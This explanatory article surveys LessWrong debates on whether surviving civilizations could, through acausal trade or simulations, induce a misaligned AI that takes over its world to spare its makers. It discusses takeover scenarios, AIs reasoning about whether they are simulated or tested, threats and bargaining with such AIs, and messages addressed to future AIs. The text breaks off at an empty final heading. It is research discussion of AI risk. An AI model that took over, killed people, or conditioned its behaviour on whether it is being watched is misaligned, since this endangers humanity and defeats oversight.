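# Whether Surviving Civilizations Could Rescue Those Destroyed by Misaligned AI

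## What a rescue would be, and who could carry it out

The idea of rescue by surviving civilizations comes from the debate over the risks of advanced AI. If an AI destroys the civilization that built it, other civilizations that fared better might still be able to save the people it killed or was about to kill. In the usual case, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, takes over one Earth and kills everyone. A very similar Earth exists in another branch, one of the diverging histories that run side by side if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. People there build an AI that does what they wanted, and they go on to settle many galaxies. No signal can pass between the two Earths, so the question is whether the second could still save anyone on the first.

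People who think a rescue is possible mostly have a trade in mind. Suppose the AI on the lost Earth is a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI that wants as much as possible of something worthless to us and values resources in proportion to their amount. If it leaves humans alive, it makes fewer paperclips because it cannot use their planet. But the surviving Earth can make paperclips in its own branch, and has the resources to make far more than one planet's worth. If the AI expected sparing its makers to result in more paperclips overall, it would have a selfish reason to spare them.

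Most of the argument took place on the discussion site LessWrong. Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argued that such hopes mostly rest on confusion. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replied that Soares had refuted the weak versions of the idea but had not addressed the strong one. Much of the detailed argument is in the comments under that reply, between Soares, Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

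### Who the survivors might be

"Survivors" here means civilizations that built advanced AI, kept it aligned, and control large resources. "Victims" are the members of a civilization whose AI took over and killed them, or would have killed them without a rescue.

The survivors most like the victims are other humans, in branches that split off from the victims' own history. On the reading of quantum mechanics that Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, measurement is not a special process, and all the possible outcomes in some way occur. Blackshaw and Franklin note that the modern version, many-worlds, is committed to a branching multiverse, which critics consider extravagant, but that it is not a fringe view among physicists and philosophers. Humans in a surviving branch cannot affect the victims' Earth. They can only rearrange matter in their own branch, to build things the AI would value, run simulations,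 or perhaps reconstruct minds. They exist only if many-worlds is true and some history that split from the victims' went well.

Who could carry out a rescue depends partly on how long ago the rescuers' branch split from the victims'. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Soares described a range of candidates, from people who branched off at the last minute and are nearly the same individuals as the victims to all evolved life. Late-branching humans would care about these victims in particular, but Soares expects nearly all of those humans to be dead too. Earlier splits include more survivors, but a great many other doomed populations would also have a claim on their charity.

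Aliens in our own universe are the only survivors who could come in person. A misaligned AI would presumably spread through the reachable universe, the matter that a civilization starting now could get to before cosmic expansion carries it out of reach. If aliens are close enough and are also expanding, the two territories will eventually touch, and the aliens can then inspect the AI's records, buy things from it or fight it. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expansionist aliens are at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some of them would already have conquered Earth. If the AI and the aliens started expanding at the same time from 100 million light years apart, each at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years.

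A LessWrong post, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens that don't exist yet* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), bases a plan on such meetings. Humanity would broadcast what it knows about alignment, along with a commitment to "defect" against any AI that does not share its makers' values, if humanity succeeds at alignment and later meets that AI's expanding territory. The post's author is fairly sure of the idea but calls its feasibility "a bit questionable".

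Other civilizations could never have any causal contact with us. They might be in our own space but too far away for light to cross the gap, or in separate universes. Their existence depends on reality being very large, which could be true in several ways. Space may be infinite. Inflation, which cosmologists place before the hot early universe, may have produced many "bubble" universes. Or every mathematically possible structure may exist, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, a view forum writers call "Tegmark IV". These civilizations can do no more than a surviving human branch can, and they have less in common with the people they would be saving. They matter to the argument because they might exist even if humans fail everywhere. Greenblatt wrote in the same comment thread that if creatures like us always fail at alignment, more competent aliens might still rescue some of us.

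### Rescue before death and after it

In a rescue before death, someone induces the AI to leave people alive. In Matolcsi's version, survivors run simulations of young AIs and reward the ones that spare their makers, so an AI that has just taken over cannot be sure whether it is in a simulation or in base reality, the physical world where the simulations are run. In another version, civilizations that do not yet know their own fate form a kind of mutual insurance pool. In both versions, the AI chooses during its takeover or soon after, before anyone has rewarded or even contacted it, so its choice depends entirely on what it predicts.

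In a rescue after death, the AI kills its victims, and somebody later runs or rebuilds them from brain scans or other records. Soares allows that an AI might scan human brains and keep the scans in case it later meets aliens who would buy them. He thinks anyone who wants to hope for rescue should talk about this kind of sale, because deals with distant buyers add a step of "logical bargaining" that mainly gives people more room to fool themselves. That seems fair, but the AI would have to forecast in this case too, since it must decide to make the scans millions of years before any buyer appears. Survivors who have no contact with the AI might also try to recover the victims by simulating them.

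### Choosing when others can predict the choice

An AI or a surviving civilization would have to decide whether to act on a prediction about someone it will never meet. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs, and three versions of it matter here. An agent using causal decision theory picks the action with the best effects. An agent using evidential decision theory picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken, counting everything the action is evidence for. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in.

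In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the causal theory gives a different answer from the other two. Two identical computer programs run in separate, identical rooms. Each can either take $100 for itself (defect) or have $500 sent to the other (cooperate), and each cares only about its own money. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. A causal reasoner holds p fixed, because nothing it does can affect the other room. It therefore expects 500p dollars from cooperating and 500p + 100 from defecting. Defecting is better by $100 whatever p is, so both programs defect and each gets $100.

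An evidential reasoner notices that p is not fixed. The two programs are identical and have the same inputs, so if one cooperates, the other does too. Cooperating therefore yields $500 and defecting yields $100. An updateless reasoner gets the same answer by asking which policy the program should have, given that it runs in both rooms.

Evidential and updateless reasoning come apart in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, put to LessWrong's readers. Omega, a perfectly honest being that predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

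0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs $100.

According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both lead an agent to refuse to pay, while an updateless agent pays. The evidential reasoner refuses because it already knows that the coin fell tails, so handing over the money would not be evidence of anything good.

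One of Nesov's commenters invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If such beings are common enough, refusing becomes the better policy. On Nesov's figures, paying is better only if 4,950 × (1 − q) is more than 10,000 × q, where q is the chance that the being you meet is No-mega. This holds for q below about 33%. The usual answer is that the puzzle stipulates Omega and gives no reason to expect its opposite. Still, the case shows that an updateless agent's choice depends on the whole range of situations it thinks it might have faced.

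Survivors are in roughly the same position as the person in counterfactual mugging who is asked to pay after the coin lands tails. Their own AI turned out well, so they gain nothing by giving resources to another branch's AI. The benefit goes to branches where alignment failed. Before anyone knew how alignment would turn out, a policy of giving those resources might have looked worthwhile, and an updateless survivor would follow it. A survivor who reasons causally doesn't have that reason to give, but might do so out of concern for the victims.

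Updateless decision theory is far from settled. Wei Dai, who originated it, wrote in the comments on Matolcsi's post that he no longer fully endorses it. He said it still seems to him better than any other specific approach he knows, but that it has open problems. In the same comments, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as if he cared about worlds that do not exist. His objection is weaker if the other branches are real, as many-worlds implies.

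### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties that cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other does. LessWrong's wiki entry *acausal trade* traces the concept to the prisoner's dilemma and to Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that people who reason alike about the same problem will reach the same answer and should choose with that in mind. In Hofstadter's example, twenty strangers may each ask for a billion dollars, and the prize is paid only if exactly one of them asks. The best shared rule is for each to ask with a one in twenty chance, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody collects. Unlike superrationality, acausal trade does not require the parties to be alike. They can have quite different goals, and neither has to be certain that the other exists.

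Applied to a rescue, it would go like this:

1. The AI infers that survivors probably exist somewhere, since other civilizations must have faced the same problem and some may have solved it. Survivors infer that AIs like this one exist.
2. Each works out what the other wants. The AI concludes that survivors want its makers left alive. The survivors conclude that it wants paperclips, or whatever it does want.
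3. Each predicts whether the other would do its part, and whether it would do so only in return.
4. If the predictions come out right, the AI spares its makers and the survivors build paperclips. Neither ever sees the other deliver.

Survivors might cheat by letting the AI keep its side of the deal and then keeping their planets. According to LessWrong's entry, a good enough predictor would foresee even a last-minute decision to cheat, so a party that would cheat never gets a deal. This is demanding, because each side must be able to predict the other, and the weaker one must have something worth the stronger one's trouble.

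Step 3 includes the words "only in return" because without them there is no trade. Soares illustrates this with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it. A clever agent playing a single prisoner's dilemma against the rock defects, because the rock cooperates whatever the agent does. Survivors who build paperclips for every AI, whether or not it spares its makers, are in the rock's position, because an AI can take its makers' planet and still get the paperclips. Survivors also have no reason to give paperclips to an AI that would spare people anyway. Soares grants that an agent benefits from being nice to rocks if most of the parties it might meet would treat it according to how it treats rocks.

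Even a weak dependence is enough if the reward is large enough. Soares shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player also to take an open box holding $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability r, the expected payoff in dollars is 1,000,000 × r for taking one box and 1,000,000 × (1 − r) + 1,000 for taking both. Taking one box is better once r passes 50.05%, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance.

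Someone who can only guess how AIs behave in general can't tell whether a particular AI will keep a bargain. Soares imagines a person who holds a misaligned AI in a box, thinks there is a 50% chance it will hand over half the universe once free, and releases it because a quarter of the universe in expectation is good enough. An AI that plans to betray the person is released on the same guess and ends up with twice as many paperclips, so it gains nothing by keeping the bargain. Survivors helped by their own superintelligence would be much better judges, because they could run the AI and watch what it does.

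Soares uses the term "logical decision theory" for a family of theories that includes updateless decision theory and the closely related functional decision theory. Agents that follow these theories treat a choice as the output of a procedure that others may predict or share. Soares stresses that this does not make them friendly. They cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want.

### Measure

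Adding up gains and losses across branches requires a weight for each branch, called its measure. Simply counting branches doesn't work because there is no natural way to divide them into units to count. In quantum mechanics, the standard measure is the squared amplitude, which also gives the probability of an outcome in an ordinary experiment.

Measure sets the price of a rescue. For a paperclip maximizer that cares about every branch, a deal is worth taking only if

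(measure of the survivors who pay) × (payment) > (measure of the branches where the AI spares its makers) × (cost of sparing them).

For a rescue to work, the AI must expect to receive more than it gives up. Suppose survivors hold 10% of the measure and victims 90%, and the AI gives up one planet to spare people. Each survivor must then offer more than nine planets. avturchin, a commenter under Matolcsi's post, arrived at about the same rate, ten planets of paperclips for every planet left to humans.

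Measure is easy to confuse with confidence. Someone may give humanity a 50% chance of surviving without believing that it survives in half of all branches. As Soares pointed out in the comments, the difficulty of alignment may be a fact about computer science that is the same in nearly every branch. In that case, humanity survives in either nearly all branches or almost none, and we don't know which. There is no agreed measure outside quantum mechanics. Greenblatt expects something like one to emerge for universes in general, but concedes that people may disagree about what it is.

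### Threats and offers

Survivors could try to influence an AI with an offer or a threat, and the difference matters in this debate. Soares uses "threat" in a technical sense, to mean a commitment to make both another party and oneself worse off in order to get the other party to do what one prefers. An offer leaves the other party at least as well off as if nobody had approached it.

Soares gives the example of an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. Survivors create a vast number of copies of it and set the reward to zero for any copy that betrays its makers. Soares expects an agent that follows logical decision theory to ignore this threat, even when giving in looks like the smaller loss, because agents known to give in attract more threats.

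Matolcsi agrees that survivors shouldn't make threats, mainly on moral grounds, and denies that his own scheme is one. A simulated AI that spares its makers receives ten real planets, and one that doesn't can still expect a server to run on. For a paperclip maximizer this looks like an offer, since the copies that get nothing don't reduce the number of paperclips it gets. Soares replied in the comments that it is a threat to an AI that cares about its experiences averaged over all its copies. Such an AI would exist once and get everything it wanted if the survivors did nothing. Once they intervene, most of its copies are in simulations, and those that don't comply are left running on servers, which lowers the average.

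## Rewarding the AI in simulations for sparing people

The idea of using simulations to restrain an AI in base reality goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson proposed it on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI. He developed it in a series of blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In his first version, a rogue AI wants only to finish a particular calculation and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware for it. Nelson publicly promised that if people ended up with a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue one and give the copy every observation the original would have had. He would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared humanity, but switch it off before then if it attacked. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not tell whether it was the original or the copy.

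### Nelson's coin puzzle

The blog posts give a simpler version with numbers. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would build an unfriendly AI by mistake, but nobody can find out which until it is too late. Suppose Alice is the one who would succeed. They toss a coin and the winner builds the AI, so people have a 50% chance of a good outcome.

Bob's AI would be a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. It would trick people into building robots to hold down its reward button, then jail or kill the people so that nobody could interfere. Nelson assigns this outcome a value of 1 for the AI. The AI could instead seize control and build the robots but let people run their own lives wherever that posed no real risk to it. This would leave it slightly worse off, so he sets the value at 0.999.

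Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build Bob's AI in a simulated world and feed it exactly the observations it would have had if Bob had won. The friendly AI will give the simulated AI its reward if it leaves people alone and cut off all reward if it doesn't.

Bob's AI now exists whichever way the coin falls. It has the same code and inputs in both cases, so it makes the same choice. Let q be its credence that it is in Alice's simulation.

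| The AI's choice | If Alice won (simulation) | If Bob won (base reality) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare people | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Take everything | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |

Sparing people is better if 0.999 is more than 1 − q, so the AI needs a credence q of just over 0.001. The threshold is low because it equals the share of its goal that the AI gives up by sparing people, here one part in a thousand. At q = 0.5, the obvious figure for a fair coin, taking everything is worth only 0.5. If the scheme works, people survive however the coin lands, though if Bob wins they live under an AI that merely tolerates them.

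AIXI would set its credence by considering every program that could have produced its observations, giving a program half as much weight for each extra bit of length. The programs for "Alice won" and "Bob won" contain the same physics and the same history up to the toss. They differ mainly in how they locate the AI in that history. Nelson suggests they would describe it as something like "the first powerful AI ever to come into existence" if Bob won, and "the second" if Alice won. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the AI would still spare people if the simulation program were up to about ten bits longer. Nelson doesn't work out how much longer it would be.

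He adds that Alice's friendly AI has to remain predictable to Bob's AI, which it is trying to deter. The version of AIXI in the puzzle assigns zero reward forever to any scenario too complex for it to compute. If Alice's AI looked too powerful to predict, Bob's AI would therefore expect no reward in the "Alice won" case and act as if it were in base reality. This behavior depends on the AI's design. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the same rule would make Bob's AI seek out scenarios it couldn't compute.

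Nelson noticed afterwards that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case with humans in his 2004 paper "Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief". Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he gets a message that someone has made a duplicate of him, whose experiences match his own, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should give serious credence to being the duplicate, and so should surrender, but described himself as "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson guessed that Elga would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

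### What a promise can do for people who lose

If Bob wins the toss, Alice can't carry out her promise. Neither can anyone who makes such a promise in a world that a misaligned AI then takes over. The promise can only help these people as evidence. An AI that finds it in its makers' writings learns that people like its makers intend to run such simulations if they succeed, and can infer that survivors elsewhere intended the same.

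This is why the people who propose these schemes want AIs to read about them. Nelson wanted the promise to be loud and public. Matolcsi writes that giving the AI this evidence was his main reason for publishing. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) addresses the AI directly and offers it around 40 arguments for keeping humans alive. It also lists the weak points of Nelson's promise: the AI may doubt that anyone will ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson would have access to it, or that the friendly AI could model the rogue one.

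Another difficulty is that people today don't know which promise would work best. Nelson's answer was the "Open Promise", a commitment to keep whichever promise would have been best to make beforehand. After a good outcome, people would ask their AI to identify that promise and act as if they had made it. Nelson limited the choice to promises that would use no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's resources and would improve its prospects by at least the same proportion. A promise that lowered the risk of destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995% would qualify. The required benefit is very small because the promise would use only a very small share of the resources of a civilization that might own galaxies.

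### From deterrence to trade

Nelson's first version suits an AI that wants to finish a calculation, because a calculation finished inside a simulation still counts. It doesn't suit a paperclip maximizer, which wants real paperclips and may conclude that nothing it does in a simulation will affect how many exist. Survivors would have to reward it with real matter outside the simulation, which would make the scheme more like a trade than a threat to switch something off.

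In 2010 Vladimir Nesov described Nelson's scheme as a case of the counterfactual mugging discussed earlier. The misaligned AI is like the person asked for $100. It gives up a small part of its world to human values because a friendly AI might have existed instead and would have given up part of its own world in return. The scheme doesn't require simulations if both AIs reason updatelessly.

Nesov wrote that people should prefer a misaligned AI to a disaster that leaves no AI at all, provided that doing so hardly reduces the chance of a friendly one. His reason was that a misaligned AI, unlike a dead planet, can trade with the friendly AIs that might have existed in its place. He later said that he was much less certain of this, and that he did not see how anyone could use it in practice.

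Nesov did not explain how either side could rely on the other. *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a LessWrong post, poses this question in a simple form. A scientist, also called Alice, has two AIs ready to run, one friendly and one that maximizes paperclips. They differ only in their goals and make decisions the same way. She tosses a coin to choose between them, it lands heads, and she starts the friendly one. Years later, the friendly AI learns about the toss and must decide whether to make paperclips for the AI that never ran.

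A commenter called cousin_it answered that it should, as long as each AI knows the other's source code. In his example, the friendly AI turns 60% of its universe into paperclips, and the paperclip maximizer would have left 40% of its universe to humanity. Without a deal, the paperclip maximizer has a 50% chance of getting a whole universe, or half a universe in expectation. With the deal, it gets 60% of a universe either way, and humanity gets 40% for certain instead of a 50% chance of everything.

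Humanity's expected share falls from 50% to 40%, so the deal is only good for humans if the first part of a universe is worth more to them than the rest. cousin_it thinks it is, and gives the example of a person who needs bread and would also like a circus ticket, each costing a dollar. That person will take a certain dollar over a 60% chance of two dollars, because going without bread is much worse than missing the circus. Another commenter thought this risk aversion was a flaw that people would be better off without. cousin_it replied that it follows from what people value, and that someone who became indifferent to risk would sometimes starve.

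To enforce the deal, cousin_it proposes a sentence S: "the friendly AI keeps its side if and only if the paperclip maximizer keeps its side". Each AI follows the rule "keep my side if and only if I can prove S in fewer than a million steps". If a short enough proof exists, both AIs find it and keep their sides, which makes S true. Both can therefore prove that if S is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. cousin_it relies on a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. If one AI's code were written to cheat, the proof would fail, and the other AI would keep its resources.

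This gives a precise meaning to "only in return", the condition that separates a trade from a gift. It is also difficult for both sides. Survivors know roughly what a misaligned AI might be like, but they do not have the source code of one in another branch. They would have to reconstruct it or rely on something weaker than proof.

### Anthropic capture and the Hail Mary

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses the simulation idea under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation may try to please whoever is running it, and this could restrain the AI even if it is not in a simulation.

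Later that year, in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considered what an AI's makers could do in advance if they did not know how to give it the values they wanted. He suggested adding a wish for something that only distant AIs can provide. His example is a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. Our AI would want as many alien AIs as possible to make one. A superintelligence could make a cookie with almost no effort and gain influence over what our AI does in return. Aliens who cared somewhat about other species could use that influence to have our AI look after the people here.

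The earlier schemes assume that the AI already cares about what happens in other branches or universes, or at least takes seriously the idea that it is in a simulation. Bostrom points out that a paperclip maximizer might value only the paperclips it makes itself and dismiss simulations as far-fetched, in which case nobody elsewhere would have anything to offer it. The wish for cookies addresses this problem by giving the AI a desire that others could satisfy.

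Bostrom also explains why the help should come through the local AI. Distant aliens may want to help us but know nothing about the particular people here. Our AI does know about them, so the aliens can reward it from afar for helping and leave the details to it.

He illustrates the possible payoff with a formula. Leaving out a small correction, the AI maximizes

U₁ × (1 + 0.1 × U₂),

where U₁ is the amount of paperclips and U₂ is the share of alien AIs that make a cookie. Suppose our AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies. If trade raises U₂ from 0 to 1%, the whole expression rises by 0.1%, so the AI would give up as much as 0.1% of its galaxies, or 10⁸, to make that happen. Bostrom then assumes that the aliens capture only 1% of this surplus, that only 1% of them care about humans at all, and that human-friendly values have only 1% of the say among those. That still leaves 100 galaxies for people. Bostrom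 gives figures ten times as large, a thousand galaxies out of 10⁹, but they don't follow from his formula with a weight of 0.1. The point survives the correction, since even one galaxy would be far more than people need to stay alive.

A superintelligence has to be able to guess what counts as a cookie, but a civilization at our level should not be able to, because it might make cookies without being able to help us. If our AI counts the share of superintelligences that make a cookie, each one has a reason to copy itself to gain more influence. Bostrom would therefore count only those that arose independently. Our AI might also find that others will get the same cookies made whatever it does, and decide to give nothing in return.

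A larger limitation is that someone has to give the AI this wish before it takes over. A wish for data files should be much easier to specify than human values, but instilling it still requires some success at alignment. The other schemes in this section are meant to work even if alignment fails completely.

### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi doesn't claim that the parts of his 2024 proposal are new, but he had not found them written up together anywhere.

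Survivors begin by simulating a large number of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must look real to an AI that has only just become able to take over its world and has not had time to build anything much smarter. Matolcsi expects ordinary computer simulations to be good enough. If they aren't, survivors could set aside real planets, let life evolve there and observe it with tiny robots. A screen of fake stars would hide what the survivors are doing with the rest of the universe.

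When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the survivors watch what it does next. They want it to stabilize the world, which includes preventing anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise to leave people unharmed. It should then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out.

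Under Matolcsi's rule, the AI has to commit itself to sparing people while it is still unsure whether its world is real, before it becomes much smarter or runs tests to find out. If it could run the tests first, an AI in base reality might discover that nobody was going to reward it, and then kill everyone. Later, as it spreads through space, it will find it harder to believe that anyone would simulate so much, but by then its own code will protect the people on Earth.

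A young AI might find it hard to rewrite its goals reliably, since that amounts to solving the alignment problem for itself. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs. He thinks this is a small burden on the AI, because it would be wise to solve that problem anyway before building smarter successors.

If the AI does all this, the survivors' own AIs check the new code, and the survivors then reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free. He would also give it two if it killed everyone physically but ran copies of their minds, provided his own AI advisers assured him that the copies had experiences like those of the originals. An AI that improved Earth could earn ten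 more planets, as long as the people living there did not really disapprove.

Soares argued that even an AI willing to bargain could not give people what they really want, because nobody knows how to specify it. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to guess what the people running a simulation would reward, much as it learned in training which answers humans approve of. Leaving people alone should be one of the easier things to guess.

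Matolcsi would demand much more from an AI that only wants to survive, protect its reward signal or complete some large but limited task. Such an AI has little use for an extra planet and a lot to lose from being switched off. In the simulation, it would have to build a successor aligned with humanity and hand over power to it. It could build in a guarantee that the successor would protect it and leave it room to finish its task. An AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that only spared people would have a 50% chance, and one that did neither would have at most 25%. If an AI instead chose not to scheme and let its makers align it, survivors would save a copy from before its values changed. They would reward that copy at least as well as an AI that took over and then gave up power, so that the proposal doesn't give AIs a reason to take over.

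Greenblatt argued in the comments that this larger demand would fail because of competition. If people could get so much from an AI by running simulations of it, so could everyone else, and the competing offers would force people to offer more. Matolcsi agreed that the demand would probably not work for this reason, but kept it in the post in case it worked on some AI. The objection is weaker against the basic request, because one planet is so little to ask for.

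### Counting simulations

In the comments, Matolcsi gives an example of how an AI might estimate its chance of being in a simulation. In it, civilizations succeed at alignment in half of all worlds, and each one that succeeds runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. An AI that has just taken over knows these facts but can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Out of every 100 worlds, 50 fail and produce 50 AIs in base reality, while the other 50 succeed and run 100 simulations. So 100 of the 150 AIs in this situation are in simulations, and the AI should put its chance of being in one at 2/3.

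More generally, if survivors hold a share p of the measure and each runs n simulations, the chance is

pn / (pn + 1 − p).

With p = 0.5, raising n from 2 to 100 brings the chance to 99%. With p = 0.01 and 1,000 simulations per survivor, it is about 91%. Survivors can make up for being rare by running more simulations if the AI accepts this way of counting, which Soares and others dispute.

Matolcsi argues that if an AI has no independent knowledge of what base reality looks like, it can't tell whether it is in a simulation by looking at details such as the strength of gravity or the name of the person who runs the AI company. An odd detail is then just as surprising in base reality as in a simulation.

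For the same reason, Matolcsi thinks survivors don't need an exact copy of the AI they want to influence, which Nelson's scheme required. He imagines two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews, living in quite different worlds. They know that one of them is in a simulation, but neither can tell which. If the simulated AI gives up a simulated planet, it will get ten real ones. If the real AI gives up a planet, it will get nothing in return. An AI that gives up a planet therefore has a 50% chance of gaining ten and a 50% chance of losing one, for an average gain of 4.5 planets. Matolcsi expects both to do it, even though the simulated AI is very different from the real one.

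### The price condition

The same arithmetic gives the price of a rescue. Suppose survivors pay r planets in each simulation where the AI spares people, and sparing people costs an AI in base reality k planets. The AI gains r with probability pn / (pn + 1 − p) and loses k with probability (1 − p) / (pn + 1 − p). The two fractions have the same denominator, so it cancels, and the AI comes out ahead if

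p × n × r > (1 − p) × k.

In Matolcsi's example, the left side is 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10 and the right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the AI would receive twenty times what it gives up.

The quantity n × r is simply the total that each surviving civilization pays out. Twenty simulations that pay one planet each are worth as much to a paperclip maximizer as two that pay ten. If every civilization that succeeds, and every AI that takes over, controls about the same amount of matter, planets can be replaced with fractions of that amount. Let f be the fraction that survivors offer and c the fraction that an AI gives up by sparing people. The price condition is then

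p × f > (1 − p) × c.

This is the rule given earlier for trade between branches, written in shares, and it rests on the same assumptions.

As an invented example, suppose survivors hold 20% of the measure and sparing people uses one billionth of an AI's resources. Survivors then have to offer more than four billionths of theirs. If they offer ten billionths, the AI's expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 billionths and its expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 billionths, so it gets two and a half times what it gives up. If survivors hold only 0.1% of the measure, the same offer gives an expected gain of 0.01 billionths and an expected loss of 0.999 billionths. Survivors would have to raise the offer about a hundredfold, to roughly one millionth of their resources.

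Survivors can't offer more than everything they have, so f can't exceed 1, and no trade is possible once p falls to about c. If c is one billionth, survivors as rare as two in a billion could in principle still secure a rescue, but they would have to give up half of what they own. Matolcsi relies on this when he says that only an astronomically low chance of success would defeat his argument. Much of the disagreement is about how large p, f and c really are.

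Nelson had already described one way the scheme could fail in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). An AI might value resources in proportion to their amount and face some minimum loss or risk in making even a tiny concession. If survivors are unwilling or unable to compensate it for that minimum, the two sides can't cooperate, however little the survivors ask for.

Misaligned AIs could want many different things, but Matolcsi argues that this shrinks both sides of the price condition equally. Survivors who build only paperclips offer nothing to an AI that wants gold obelisks, so suppose they divide what they offer among a million equally likely goals. An AI with one of those goals gets a millionth of the total, but AIs with that goal also hold only a millionth of the measure of failed worlds, so they have to make only a millionth of the concessions.

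One commenter objected that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goal, there are about 10³⁰ possible goals, more than any civilization could reward. Matolcsi replied that each civilization can pick one goal at random and deal only with AIs that have it. If the choice is made by a quantum process, different branches pick different goals, so every goal gets its share across all the branches. For this to work, survivors must pick each goal about as often as it arises. Matolcsi expects them to learn these frequencies by simulating how such AIs come about.

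Matolcsi also suggests ways to influence an AI that decides people like its makers could never have solved alignment. Survivors could run some simulations with humans who are less competent and worse coordinated than they were, so that an AI with hopeless makers would have to allow for more capable humans outside. They could also simulate Earths in much smaller universes, so that an AI would suspect that the world outside was vastly bigger and that a tiny part of it would be worth more than everything it could see. Finally, they could tamper with the simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chances, which would give every AI a reason to distrust its own low estimates. He is unsure whether the tampering would be ethical.

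### Prediction instead of simulation

The price condition depends only on the total payment, so Greenblatt and several other commenters think that survivors may not need simulations. Ordinary acausal trade should be enough if survivors can predict the AI's choice accurately, and if the AI reasons evidentially or updatelessly and values resources roughly in proportion to their amount. The AI can then accept even if it is certain that it is in base reality.

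Another commenter made the point with the example of two people who could fight over a pie, one of whom would almost certainly win. They might agree to give the weaker person a small share, roughly in proportion to that person's chance of winning. The weaker person can't increase the share by promising to run many simulations of the stronger one after winning, because the stronger one could run simulations too and would usually have more resources for it. The split depends on each side's chance of winning and how much it would give up.

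Prediction would also avoid the moral problem that simulated people might suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to fill the simulations with unconscious imitations of people, or with actors from outside, and otherwise wants to give the inhabitants an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed. The AI itself could not be replaced in this way, because if survivors refused to simulate conscious AIs, a conscious AI in base reality would know it was not in a simulation, and the scheme would not affect it. If survivors could predict an AI's choice by studying its code, they would not have to create it.

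Matolcsi accepts most of this but would still run the simulations, because an AI that takes over might not reason the way Greenblatt describes. If it uses causal decision theory, a distant prediction gives it no reason to spare anyone. But if it might be in a simulation, it has a reason, since sparing people might cause it to receive ten planets. Matolcsi suspects that many AIs would reason this way, as he thinks many people do. He also doubts that anyone can predict such a complicated mind accurately without more or less running it. He expects the simulations to use few resources compared with the rewards, so a million simulations that each give the AI ten planets would use about as much as one prediction that earns it ten million. The simulations would also influence AIs that respond to the odds of being in one.

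Greenblatt points out that most of the sacrifice involved in sparing people comes during the AI's takeover and just afterwards, when the AI may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilizations will do. If its choice at that stage does not depend on whether they would reward it, they have no reason to do so. He thinks a binding and well-specified commitment by humanity might solve this problem, though people would only be saved if civilizations in other branches, or aliens, made similar commitments. Using simulations requires less predictive ability, because the AI only has to suspect that someone is watching and guess what they would like to see.

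## A mutual insurance agreement among civilizations

If people can be saved only when civilizations elsewhere also commit resources to saving them, those civilizations need a reason to do so. One reason is kindness. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt proposed another reason, that every civilization at our stage would want the same insurance.

Greenblatt reached this idea while arguing with Soares about numbers. He had supposed that evolved life ends up with 1% of the measure and spends a millionth of its resources on saving aliens from AIs, so that one part in 100 million of everything goes to saving them. Soares was willing to accept the 1%, but he doubted that successful civilizations would spend a millionth on strangers when they could help populations more like themselves, and he knew of no argument from decision theory that they should. Greenblatt conceded that the case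 is clearer for a civilization saving its own lost branches, then argued for saving aliens too.

### How the agreement works

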